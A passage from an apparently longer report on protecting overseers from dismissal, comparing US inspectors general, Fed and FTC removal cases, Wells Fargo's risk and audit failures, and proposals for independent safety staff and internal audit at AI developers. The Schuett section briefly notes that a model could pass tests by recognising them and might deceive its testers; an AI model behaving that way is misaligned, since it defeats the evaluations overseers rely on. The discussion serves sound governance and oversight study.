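Protection against dismissal is weaker. The President must tell Congress 30 days before removing or transferring an inspector general, and must give a "substantive rationale". Congress has required advance notice since 2008 and added the rationale requirement in 2022, after Trump removed two inspectors general in 2020 because, according to The Washington Times (2025), he had lost confidence in them. The President also generally cannot put an inspector general on leave during the 30 days, as the Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2023) explained. But the act does not limit the President's reasons for removal, according to an earlier CRS analysis. The act delays a removal and makes it public, and relies on Congress to object.

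Inspectors general at some smaller bodies have stronger protection from removal. Where a board or commission runs an agency, two-thirds of the board or commission must agree in writing to remove the inspector general. The Postal Service's inspector general has a seven-year term and can be removed only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and only if seven of the nine postal governors and three members of a separate regulator agree.

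### The dismissals of January 2025

Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to AccessWDUN (2025). Only two cabinet agencies kept their inspectors general. Agencies then cut the dismissed officials off from their devices, networks and buildings. The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" in a statement, Government Executive (2025) reported. Congress had received neither advance notice nor a reason for each dismissal.

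Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In a filing quoted by CJME, the Justice Department argued that the President could remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions", because the notice rule and the removal power were in separate sentences. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate the eight. *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), from Bloomberg Government, explains that she did not consider the loss of 30 days' work an irreparable harm, which a court must find before ordering reinstatement. Trump could also have given Congress notice and removed them again a month later.

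Reyes did not decide whether Congress could constitutionally limit the President in this way, and postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on a similar case. By then Trump had nominated replacements for at least four of the eight. In July 2026, almost 18 months after the dismissals, both sides were still preparing to ask for a final judgment, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

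The notice rule therefore did not delay the dismissals. The judge's reasoning was sound given the act's terms, since a right to 30 more days in office is worth about a month's pay. If the act had allowed removal only for misconduct, the eight inspectors general would have had much more to lose, and "changing priorities" would not have been a sufficient reason to remove them.

### Measuring the effect on oversight

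When a President dismisses an inspector general, the office's auditors stay, and a deputy whom the inspector general named in advance normally takes over at once. The President may choose another person, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and pick someone who meets certain conditions, such as having worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 days of the previous year. These rules make it hard to give the job to a political aide, even temporarily.

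The outcome of the lawsuit depended on harm to the dismissed officials, and the court did not establish whether their offices found fewer problems afterwards. Researchers could compare the agencies that lost their inspectors general with those that kept them, because a public website holds most of their reports since 2014. A simple count of reports could mislead, though, because the law requires many audits every year and an office will probably keep producing these whoever leads it. A cautious acting head would be more likely to drop investigations that the office starts on its own initiative, so researchers would need to count those separately. Fewer reports could also mean that a new inspector general was pursuing larger cases, or that the agency had shrunk.

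### Fixed terms at the Federal Reserve

The governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have protection that inspectors general lack. They serve 14-year terms, and the President can remove them only "for cause". The terms are staggered so that one of the seven seats normally opens every two years. A President can therefore expect to fill two seats in four years, unless other governors leave early. The Federal Reserve also funds itself from interest on government securities, so Congress cannot use the annual budget to put pressure on it.

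Trump tried to remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in August 2025 over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she took office. She sued and kept her job while the case continued, an arrangement the Supreme Court let stand by five votes to four in June 2026. According to *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), another CRS paper, the Court held that the President must tell a governor the charges and allow a reply before removing them, and that judges can review whether the cause is sufficient. That depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.

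The majority worried that the threat of dismissal would influence even governors who were never dismissed. If any old mistake could serve as a pretext for removing a governor, it wrote, the threat would "weigh on him as he decided what to say and how to vote". Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* reads this as a willingness to examine whether a President's stated reason is the real one. Cook's case is not over, because Trump could try to remove her again using a proper procedure. But she was still in office ten months after his first attempt, whereas the inspectors general had lost access to their buildings almost immediately.

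### Trump v. Slaughter

On the same day, the Court decided the case Reyes had been waiting for, which concerned the dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its commissioners served seven-year terms, and by law the President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump dismissed Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

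In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled that the President can dismiss commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. They reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one President, so anyone who exercises part of that power must answer to the President, who must be free to dismiss them. The Court considered the FTC's work executive, including issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection from dismissal and that Congress had relied on when it set up other independent agencies.

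| Office | Term | Grounds for removal | Required procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general of a cabinet department | Indefinite | Any | 30 days' notice to Congress, with reasons |
| Inspector general of the Postal Service | 7 years, renewable | Cause | Consent of seven governors and three outside regulators |
| FTC commissioner, before June 2026 | 7 years | Inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance | Not at issue in *Slaughter* |
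| FTC commissioner, since June 2026 | 7 years | Any | None that limits the President's choice |
| Federal Reserve governor | 14 years | Cause | Notice and a chance to respond |

Dozens of other agencies have for-cause removal protections like the FTC's. According to *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), also from CRS, those protections are now on "precarious legal footing", and the Federal Reserve is so far the only clear exception. The Court based the exception on the history of the country's first national banks. The three dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

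The Court did not decide how its ruling applies to lower-ranking officials, including those whom agency heads appoint, or to ordinary civil servants, but lower courts have since begun to. In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, ruled for Maurene Comey, a dismissed prosecutor (Wagner, 2026, in Government Executive). The Justice Department had dismissed her summarily, citing the President's constitutional powers and, in general terms, the laws of the United States. *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026) sets out the protection she had, under which managers may remove such employees only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of the service", after notice and a chance to reply. In December another court let an immigration judge challenge a similar dismissal, as Wagner reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration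 judge*. Unless higher courts overturn these decisions, a government lawyer may be harder to dismiss than the head of an independent agency.

*Slaughter* directly removed little protection from the inspectors general of the big departments, because the President could already dismiss them for any reason. But the decision makes it doubtful that Congress could give them stronger protection. Their supporters can cite a passage in which the Court distinguished the power to sue from powers that are merely "investigative and informative", which may not be executive at all. That argument may fail, however, because inspectors general work inside the President's own departments.

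### Caputo's proposal for OpenAI

In October 2024, Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, suggested in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that AI developers copy the independent agencies. This was three months before the dismissals of the inspectors general and five months before those at the FTC. Caputo (2024) used OpenAI as his example. He noted that the chief executive chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, while the board relied on that group for the information it needed to check the chief executive. Independent directors could therefore do little if the staff below them were not independent too.

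He proposed these changes for the advisory group and the Preparedness team:

- The board would have to ratify appointments, where previously the chief executive only consulted it.
- Members would have protection against removal.
- OpenAI would set aside money for their work that did not depend on the company's continued growth.

Caputo did not specify how long members should serve, what would count as a good reason to dismiss them, or who would settle a dispute. The experience of the inspectors general suggests these details matter a lot.

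*Slaughter* does not stop a company from adopting the plan. The decision concerns the President's constitutional powers, and a company's directors are free to limit what their chief executive may do. But the Court did remove one of Caputo's two main examples of the model working in government.

### How the protections would have worked at OpenAI

Most of the people who led OpenAI's safety teams were not dismissed. The company reassigned Aleksander Mądry, his successor at Preparedness stepped down, and Jan Leike resigned. A rule that covered only dismissal would have helped none of them. The Inspector General Act is a better model because it treats a transfer like a removal. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to give its board 30 days' notice and a reason before reassigning Mądry. The act's rule on deputies would also have been useful during the long gap after his successor left.

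Protecting individuals also does little if the company can abolish their team, as the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI did with Preparedness in July 2026. By contrast, when the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, the agency's inspector general's office survived because Congress had created it by law. The office now oversees the same aid money at the State Department. A developer could similarly write its safety function into its charter, so that a research executive could not dissolve it in a reorganisation.

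The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around October 2026 might have gained more from such protection. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which relates closely to their jobs and could well be good cause under a standard like the one in Cook's case. But OpenAI would have had to present its evidence to someone other than their managers and let the researchers respond before dismissing them. They might still have lost their jobs, but their former colleagues would have had better grounds for believing that the stated reason was the real one. Caputo's plan would have to extend beyond the two bodies he named to cover these researchers.

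Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. American courts are usually reluctant to make a private company rehire an employee and tend to award money instead, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford. The courts are also slow. Reyes ruled eight months after the inspectors general lost their jobs, enough time for a developer that releases a major model every 110 days to release two.

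A better rule would make a dismissal invalid until an independent body approved it. The closest model in government is the two-thirds vote needed to remove an inspector general at agencies run by boards, because it covers a single overseer inside an organisation that has its own directors. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's safety committee, which can already halt a release, could hold this power. The rule would be much weaker at SpaceX, where Elon Musk could replace any director who voted against him.

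A reserve fund could pay safety researchers' salaries, but they also need computing power and access to unreleased models, which only the company can provide. AI developers could easily copy the budget rule for inspectors general by showing directors both what the safety team requested and what executives granted. This might have exposed the Superalignment team's reported shortage of computing power sooner, and executives would at least have had to explain why they granted less than the team requested.

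### Slower decisions and accountability

Caputo concedes that his plan would slow a company down, because protected staff could obstruct decisions and money spent on safety is not available for developing AI's benefits. He notes that courts had been turning against independent agencies for much the same reason, which they call a loss of "energy in the executive". He argues that the case for protecting dissenters is stronger in a company, because a President is supposed to serve the public, whereas a developer's leaders also serve investors. He still considers government regulation necessary, and doubts that internal protections would be enough, given how quickly Sam Altman returned after OpenAI's board dismissed him.

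Protecting people from dismissal can slow a company, but how much depends on their powers. An agency can continue a programme while its inspector general audits it, so protecting auditors need not delay the work. Staff who must approve a release, however, can delay it a great deal. Under Caputo's plan, the advisory group would still only make recommendations, so it would be closer to an inspector general than to the FTC.

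One objection to protecting officials from dismissal is that they then answer to nobody. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that when a President controls the whole executive branch, voters know whom to blame for its mistakes, and that agencies free of the President often end up deferring to Congress instead. In a company, the protection is meant to make safety staff defer to the board. But if a safety team protected from dismissal blocked a useful medical model out of excessive caution, patients could not vote it out, and the chief executive could fairly disclaim responsibility. Protecting only staff who report to the board, and leaving the final decision with executives, keeps executives responsible for that decision, though it also lets them ignore the report.

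Someone also has to check the overseers' work and conduct. Inspectors general review the quality of each other's audits, and a committee of their national council investigates accusations against them. Safety staff at a single developer have no such group of peers within the company, though safety staff at rival companies or outside evaluators such as METR could do some of this checking.

Isolation is harder to prevent by rule, because no law makes an engineer mention a worrying result in informal conversation. Colleagues may stop telling things to staff who cannot be dismissed, particularly if anything they say can reach the board within a week. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine, which helps their staff build expertise. They have also had a legal right to see records since 1978, but Congress had to strengthen it in 2016, which suggests that some agencies had found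 ways around it.

Protection can also keep the wrong person in a job. Fourteen years is a reasonable term for a central banker, but a head of AI safety appointed for that long in 2023 would serve until 2037, long after the methods they knew had become obsolete. The one-year terms of OpenAI's advisory group and of the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors give too little protection. A non-renewable term of about five years would be longer than any head of safety at OpenAI has served so far, and the holder would have no reason to please whoever decides on reappointment.

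## Banks and listed firms: risk officers and internal auditors

Banks have employed risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and there are enough banks and listed companies to compare statistically, which is not possible with the handful of AI developers. The best-documented failure is at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, where branch employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for.

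In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $190 million in penalties and revealed that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales practices. The fullest account is the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors commissioned from a law firm. The lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. However, the directors were judging events that happened during their own tenure, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that they had overlooked their own role.

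### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

The Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, set yearly targets for the number of products its staff sold, such as checking accounts and credit cards. Its leaders called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked the districts. In early 2012 a branch banker could earn a quarterly bonus of $250 for about nine qualifying sales a day, or $800 for 13.

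Those are small sums, and employees who broke the rules blamed pressure from managers more often than the bonus. Many believed they could lose their jobs for missing a target. A board that examines only bonus formulas can therefore miss the stronger incentive.

The division tried to measure the quality of new accounts as well as their number, by tracking the share into which customers put more than a trivial amount of money. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if this share fell below 85%. Some employees satisfied both measures by moving a customer's money from an existing account into a new one, sometimes without permission. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts that employees might have opened and funded in this way. As with China's limits on accidental deaths, the people under pressure to meet the targets also produced the figures.

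Allegations of sales misconduct at Wells Fargo rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, nearly tripling per employee. The share of new accounts with money in them fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. After the bank began to ease its sales targets in 2013, allegations fell and the share recovered to over 95%. The bank also tightened its monitoring after critical newspaper articles that year, so the easier targets may not be the only cause of these improvements.

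### Leaders who had succeeded for too long

In 2004, an internal investigator at Wells Fargo reported that employees felt they could not meet their sales goals without cheating and feared being fired if they missed them. The investigator recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. The report reached the chief auditor at the time, an employment lawyer and several managers. The directors' lawyers found no sign that anyone took it further, and the bank kept the goals for another 12 years.

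The investigators had a good deal of independence. They apparently felt no pressure to drop cases and did not think managers could overrule their findings. But they dealt with individual rule-breakers, and the people who had set the targets were the ones with the authority to change them.

John Stumpf joined a predecessor of Wells Fargo in 1982 and became chief executive in 2007. Carrie Tolstedt ran the branches from 2002 and the whole community banking division from 2007 until 2016. Stumpf considered her the "most brilliant" community banker he had ever met, and the bank's directors concluded that his long working relationship with her had influenced his judgement. In 2013 he asked how many employees the division was dismissing for sales misconduct and learned that it was about 1% a year. He and Tolstedt took this as a sign that the other 99% were behaving properly.

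The argument for long tenure requires that leaders stay long enough to bear the consequences, and Stumpf did. He resigned in October 2016 and gave up or repaid about $69 million in pay. But after decades of success with the same sales model, he had not believed such losses were likely.

### Risk officers who answered to the business

Each division at Wells Fargo had its own risk staff, who reported to the division's head. Claudia Russ Anderson was the Community Bank's group risk officer from 2004 to 2016, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. She reported primarily to Tolstedt, the division's head, and only secondarily to the bank's central risk department.

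The directors found that Russ Anderson played down problems and filtered what others learned. In 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many people the division had dismissed for sales misconduct. She challenged the investigators' figures, and the bank left the total out of its report. The report mentioned 230 dismissals, but the division had dismissed 1,327 people in 2014 alone.

The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could speak to the board, but this was of limited use while the division controlled the facts he needed to report. He depended on Russ Anderson for information and could not give the division orders. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told him that the sales goals were unrealistic. Tolstedt then told Stevens to stop talking to him. Loughlin thought the instruction was ridiculous, but he could do little except try to persuade Tolstedt. He asked her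 staff to explain the goals to a committee of senior managers, and they dismissed some of his questions in their presentation. In his self-review for 2013 he wrote that he "should have pushed harder."

Russ Anderson denies wrongdoing. She told American Banker that Wells Fargo was no worse than other banks and that 5,300 dismissals amounted to less than one per branch per year. The dismissal rate is correct, but it includes only the employees the bank caught.

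### Auditors with a direct line to the board

Internal audit had the formal independence that the risk officers lacked. The chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee, as the IIA recommends. His department nevertheless rated the division's handling of sales misconduct "Effective" in December 2013, two months after the *Los Angeles Times* first wrote about it. The department also rated the division's culture "Strong" for 2013 and 2014.

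The auditors tested whether the bank investigated complaints and dismissed guilty employees, and they passed the controls because it did. In 2012 they also reviewed the branch bonus plans, but they mainly read the documents and didn't interview bankers about how the plans affected them. They considered the causes of misconduct a matter for the business and its risk staff. An AI developer's auditors could make the same mistake by confirming that staff had run every required test without asking whether the tests would detect a dangerous model.

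The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, took a harsher view. According to its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), Julian knew of the problem by 2013 but neither planned audits that would have exposed it nor reported it properly. He also attended meetings of the committee that recommended executives' bonuses. In 2016 he failed to tell the committee about three adverse findings, one of them from his own department, and its memo gave Russ Anderson and other leaders of the division the highest assessment for managing risk.

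Paul McLinko, who directed audits of the division, told his staff he wanted its leaders to consider them "more of a partner" than an auditor. The OCC found that he promised those leaders there would be no surprises in reports to the board, and that Russ Anderson changed a draft audit report. An OCC examiner accepted that auditors should be partners of the company, but not of the unit they audit.

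Both men contested the case, arguing that only the IIA's standards applied to them. Their expert witnesses said the two men had met the standards expected of auditors. The OCC replied that the IIA's standards are a baseline and banks must do more. Even if the OCC was right, an AI developer that adopts the IIA's standards should not assume they would have prevented what happened at Wells Fargo.

### What Wells Fargo changed

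The bank abolished its sales goals in October 2016, and later that year gave branch staff more of their pay as salary and based their bonuses on customer service. It split the posts of chairman and chief executive. It also moved 4,100 risk employees from the divisions to the central risk department in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017.

The directors cut executives' pay by more than $180 million. Eight senior leaders, including the heads of risk and audit, lost about $32 million between them. Overseers often have something to lose by speaking up, but here the heads of risk and audit lost money because the people below them had not spoken up effectively.

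Wells Fargo changed its organisation chart in months, but took most of a decade to convince the Federal Reserve that the new arrangement worked. In 2018 the Federal Reserve stopped the bank from increasing its total assets until it improved its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted this limit after seven years, and the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of its action the following March.

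The OCC largely abandoned its penalties against individuals. In January 2025 the OCC (2025) announced penalties of $10 million against Russ Anderson, $7 million against Julian and $1.5 million against McLinko. Three months later it settled with Julian and McLinko, the two auditors, for $150,000 in total, about 1% of what the bank had paid them from 2012 to 2016. The agency dropped Russ Anderson's fine in October, according to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025).

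The parties settled before any appeals court had ruled on the findings. The OCC maintains that its actions were justified, while Russ Anderson considers the outcome a vindication. She described nine years of disrupted family life and fear of bankruptcy, so the fine was not the only deterrent. But an overseer deciding whether to object to a powerful colleague will probably worry more about the next promotion than about a regulator's decision years later.

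### Do banks with stronger risk officers lose less?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether the standing of risk officers made a difference across the industry. They studied 72 listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007, and built a yearly index of each group's risk function for 1994 to 2009. The index combines six items:

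- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives;
- the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

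They compared this index with the bank's "tail risk" a year later, defined as its average share price fall on the worst 5% of trading days. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. The table gives the difference in tail risk associated with an index one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between banks.

| Comparison | Difference in tail risk |
|---|---|
| Between banks, 1995–2010 | 5.4% lower |
| Within the same bank over time, 1995–2010 | 13.2% lower |
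| Between banks in 2007 and 2008, using the index from before the crisis | 10.6% lower |

These figures are relative to the average, so a 13.2% reduction means losing about 4.1% on a typical bad day instead of 4.7%. The benefit is worthwhile but modest. Banks with stronger risk functions before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

Cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and take fewer risks, in which case the officers would contribute little to the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. The banks that lost the most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for permanent differences in caution, but a bank may become more cautious and promote its risk officer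 in the same year. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result.

It is also unclear what the risk officers prevented. Banks with a stronger risk function at first seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but the difference became statistically insignificant once the researchers controlled more fully for bank size. Wells Fargo is an awkward case too, because it came through 2008 relatively well and its managers credited the same decentralised approach to risk that later kept Loughlin from learning what was happening in the branches.

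The index measures a risk officer's importance better than it measures independence, since it omits who can dismiss the officer and to whom the officer reports. Anthropic's safety officers, who have both been wealthy co-founders, would have scored high on this sort of measure even though they had a large stake in the company's success. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that US banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the crisis than those where the officer reported to the chief executive. The same doubt about cautious banks applies to this finding.

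### Independent auditors also need to be competent

Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, surveyed heads of internal audit at 189 companies to study independence and competence together. They judged independence largely by how far the board's audit committee, rather than management, oversaw the auditors. They counted a large gap between profit and cash that normal business did not explain as one sign of poor accounting, because managers can use such gaps to make their results look better. Companies whose internal auditors were both independent and competent tended to have better accounting, and neither quality was enough alone.

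NASA's safety staff lacked the analysts to argue with the shuttle programme, so independence alone would not have helped them much. An AI developer could likewise create an independent audit team that did not understand the models. The finding also gives some support to keeping safety staff close to research.

A direct line to the board can make internal auditors less willing to report risk. *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment in which experienced internal auditors assessed the risk of fraud. Those who were to report to the audit committee felt more personally threatened by delivering bad news than those who were to report to management, and they rated the risk lower. The likely reason is that a manager can deal with bad news quietly, whereas a report to the board may embarrass people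 who can still damage the auditor's career. Staff who report to directors therefore also need protection from the managers they embarrass.

Chief executives often help choose the person who will audit them. For *A Critical Analysis of the Independence of the Internal Audit Function*, Christopher, Sarens and Leung (2009) surveyed heads of audit in Australia. They considered it a serious threat to independence when the audit committee did not have sole responsibility for appointing, dismissing and evaluating the head of audit. They also listed management's habit of treating the auditor as a "partner" as a threat. The survey did not measure what harm resulted from these threats.

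Research on the appointment of directors offers better statistical evidence. In *CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements*, Carcello, Neal and colleagues (2011) found that independent, financially expert audit committees were associated with fewer corrections to companies' published accounts only where the chief executive had no formal part in choosing directors. If this applies more widely, giving a board committee the power to appoint a head of AI safety would achieve little where the chief executive chooses the board, as at SpaceX.

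All of this research concerns outcomes that are easier to observe than AI risk. Accounting has detailed rules, companies that break them may have to publish a correction, and thousands of companies produce accounts every year. When an AI safety team succeeds, no disaster happens, and it may be impossible to tell whether the team prevented one or the danger was never there. Surveys may also be biased, because heads of audit are describing their own departments and those with something to hide may not reply. The audit studies are therefore more useful for suggesting how independence fails than for predicting how much a reform would reduce the danger from AI.

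### How long should leaders and auditors stay?

*CEO Tenure and Earnings Management* (Ashiq Ali and Weining Zhang, 2015), the best-known study of the subject, found that US companies overstated their profits more in a chief executive's early years than in later ones. Ali and Zhang reasoned that investors are still judging a new chief executive's ability, so a flattering result does more for that person's reputation. The pattern was weaker where directors and investors monitored the company closely. Profits were also more overstated in a chief executive's final year, but this appeared only after Ali and Zhang controlled for the early years.

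The final-year result is consistent with the worry that a departing leader can leave the consequences of their decisions to a successor. The early-year result suggests that a safety function may also need more protection just after a new leader arrives, especially one appointed to speed things up. Applying these results about profits to safety is a guess. But a new leader may also find it easier to admit past mistakes, as Jared Isaacman did at NASA.

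Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks whose chief executives had served longer tended to have weaker risk functions, even after controlling for size and other differences. Those banks also had higher tail risk in a simple comparison, but that link disappeared after controlling for other characteristics. These findings are compatible with Ali and Zhang's, because new chief executives have more to prove, while established ones have had more time to surround themselves with people who will not challenge them.

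Wider research gives no clear answer on the ideal length of service. *CEO Tenure*, a 2021 review by Darouichi, Kunisch and colleagues, found mixed and fragmented results. The question is hard to answer partly because performance affects tenure. Boards tend to remove chief executives who fail, so those still in post after ten years are an unusually successful group, and comparing them with newcomers does not show how the extra years affected them.

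The audit profession relies more on judgement than on tenure limits for heads of audit. The Chartered IIA's code of practice in Britain advises audit committees to discuss a head of audit's independence every year once they have served for seven years. This lets experienced people stay in the job but makes the board consider whether they have become too comfortable. However, the directors making that assessment may have grown comfortable with the head of audit too.

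Short service is also risky, especially when auditors hope to work next for the people they are auditing. Some companies send future managers through internal audit to train them. Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) found in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* that these companies had less reliable accounts, although other controls could reduce the problem. The rotating chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in a similar position to these auditors.

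At Wells Fargo, Russ Anderson had been in her post for nine years when the newspaper articles appeared, while Julian had been chief auditor for just over a year. The OCC accused both of failing to report the problem properly. A tenure limit would have removed Russ Anderson sooner, but her successor would still have worked for Tolstedt.

### Should AI risk evaluators receive cash instead of shares?

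AI developers pay many employees, including those who assess whether a model is safe, partly in shares. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so an evaluator who reports a serious safety problem may lose a large sum. Some people concerned about AI risk argue that developers should remove this conflict of interest by paying evaluators only in cash.

A hypothetical evaluator who owns $3 million of shares and recommends a delay that lowers the share price by 5% would lose $150,000. If the company employed 50 evaluators and gave each of them $600,000 of shares a year, replacing those shares with cash would cost $30 million a year. A small start-up might not be able to afford that, but Anthropic earns more than $30 million in a day.

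One argument for giving evaluators a financial stake is that colleagues have more reason to believe a warning that will lose the evaluator money. But some evaluators will withhold accurate warnings because they would lose too much. A company with a sound process would judge a warning by the evidence, whether or not the evaluator lost money by giving it. Few companies have such a process, so the financial loss may be a useful signal in practice, though probably less useful than a frank assessment.

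Others worry that researchers may listen less readily to a separately paid group that looks like an internal police force than to colleagues who share their financial stake in the company. McLinko's record at Wells Fargo suggests that overseers can compromise too much to be accepted. Evaluators will still miss things if nobody talks to them, but it is not obvious that owning shares would make colleagues talk to them.

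It is also hard to decide who counts as an evaluator. Senior executives usually make the final decision on a release, and they often hold far more shares than the staff who advise them. If only the advisers were paid in cash, their advice would be more independent, but the executives would have the same conflict of interest as before. A strict division between evaluators and other staff would also discourage researchers from moving into safety work if it meant giving up future shares.

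One more inventive suggestion is to pay evaluators a large prize if events prove them right, but few people could afford to wait for it, and a warning that the company heeded might never be proved right. Another is to issue shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and beneficial. Someone would then have to decide whether it had, perhaps many years later and under pressure from everyone who stood to be paid.

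Research on auditors' pay gives some support to the case for cash. DeZoort, Houston and Peters (2001) ran an experiment with outside auditors, who check a company's accounts and can save time by using its internal auditors' work. *The Impact of Internal Auditor Compensation and Role on External Auditors' Planning Judgments and Decisions* reported that outside auditors were less willing to rely on internal auditors' subjective work when the internal auditors received incentive pay. Assessing a new AI model's dangers is more subjective than most auditing.

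Chen, Chung and colleagues (2017) examined actual audit fees in *Does Incentive-Based Compensation for Chief Internal Auditors Impact Objectivity?* Companies that tied the head of internal audit's pay to company performance tended to pay more for their outside audit, which suggests that the outside auditors saw more risk and either did more work or charged extra for the risk. The higher fees could also reflect complexity, since complex companies may both cost more to audit and use more performance pay. Both studies suggest that experienced professionals have less trust in internal auditors who are paid this way, though neither shows that these auditors concealed anything. That loss of trust matters if a developer wants outsiders to believe its safety reports.

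In its 2009 principles on pay, the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of regulators and central banks, said that banks should pay risk and compliance staff independently of the business areas they oversee. It did not forbid paying them in shares of the bank as a whole. This compromise makes sense for a bank with dozens of businesses, where one unit's profits barely move the share price. The argument for paying evaluators in cash is stronger at an AI developer whose value depends mostly on a single family of models than at such a bank, because a share in the company is close to a share in the product they are judging.

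Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would not remove the other pressures on them, since a manager who wants a release can still block a promotion or end a contract. At Wells Fargo, fear of losing their jobs drove branch staff more than their bonuses did. If a developer took away evaluators' shares without raising their salaries to match, its best evaluators would have a reason to move to research, and Abbott and colleagues' results suggest that the independence of those who stayed would be much less useful.

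## Internal audit proposals and legal duties for AI developers

Banks have internal auditors because their regulators require it. AI developers faced no such requirement in 2023, when Schuett argued that they should set up internal audit. Since then, the European Union, California and New York have adopted rules that affect how developers organise their safety work, but none gives safety staff the kind of protection from dismissal that Caputo proposed for OpenAI.

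### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett starts from the weaknesses of developers' own risk assessments. Staff may never test for the capability that turns out to be dangerous. A laboratory result may not hold once millions of people use the model. The people who test a model during training are often the ones building it, and they want to finish it. Most tests also measure only a model's behaviour, so a model that behaved well because it recognised the test would pass.

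He proposes a response to each weakness. Auditors could question how staff choose their tests and find out what other companies test for. They could use early results to predict later ones, which would show how far the results can be trusted. They could sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results and challenge interpretations that seem too optimistic. Auditors with the technical skill could also investigate whether a model can deceive its testers. This work is more demanding than that of Wells Fargo's auditors, who mainly confirmed that the bank followed its procedures.

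Schuett also thinks better information would help directors. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman reportedly felt he had withheld important facts from them. Schuett admits that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome, but the directors might at least have had a written audit finding to show the employees who threatened to leave.

Auditors could also receive complaints. An engineer who believes a model is dangerous, and whose manager threatens to fire them, could report the concern to an auditor who does not work for that manager. Because the auditor also works for the company, the engineer would not have to reveal secrets to an outsider.

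One of the three limits Schuett concedes is that internal audit could delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He replies that a delay may be in the company's own interest, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example only partly supports him, because investors were probably also worried that Google was losing to OpenAI, and a later launch would not have reassured them.

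Schuett also accepts that managers can capture an audit team, as happened at Wells Fargo, and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. He recommends that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. The shortage of people with both skills may be the most serious limit, given Abbott and colleagues' finding that independent auditors who lacked competence did not improve companies' accounts. The studies Schuett cites in favour of internal audit come from other industries, where it is associated with stronger controls and less fraud. He does not want to rely on companies to adopt internal audit voluntarily and expects that governments will eventually have to regulate.

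### Four choices that affect auditors' independence

Schuett did not settle how an audit team would work from day to day. Gomez and colleagues address that question by examining four choices a developer would have to make.

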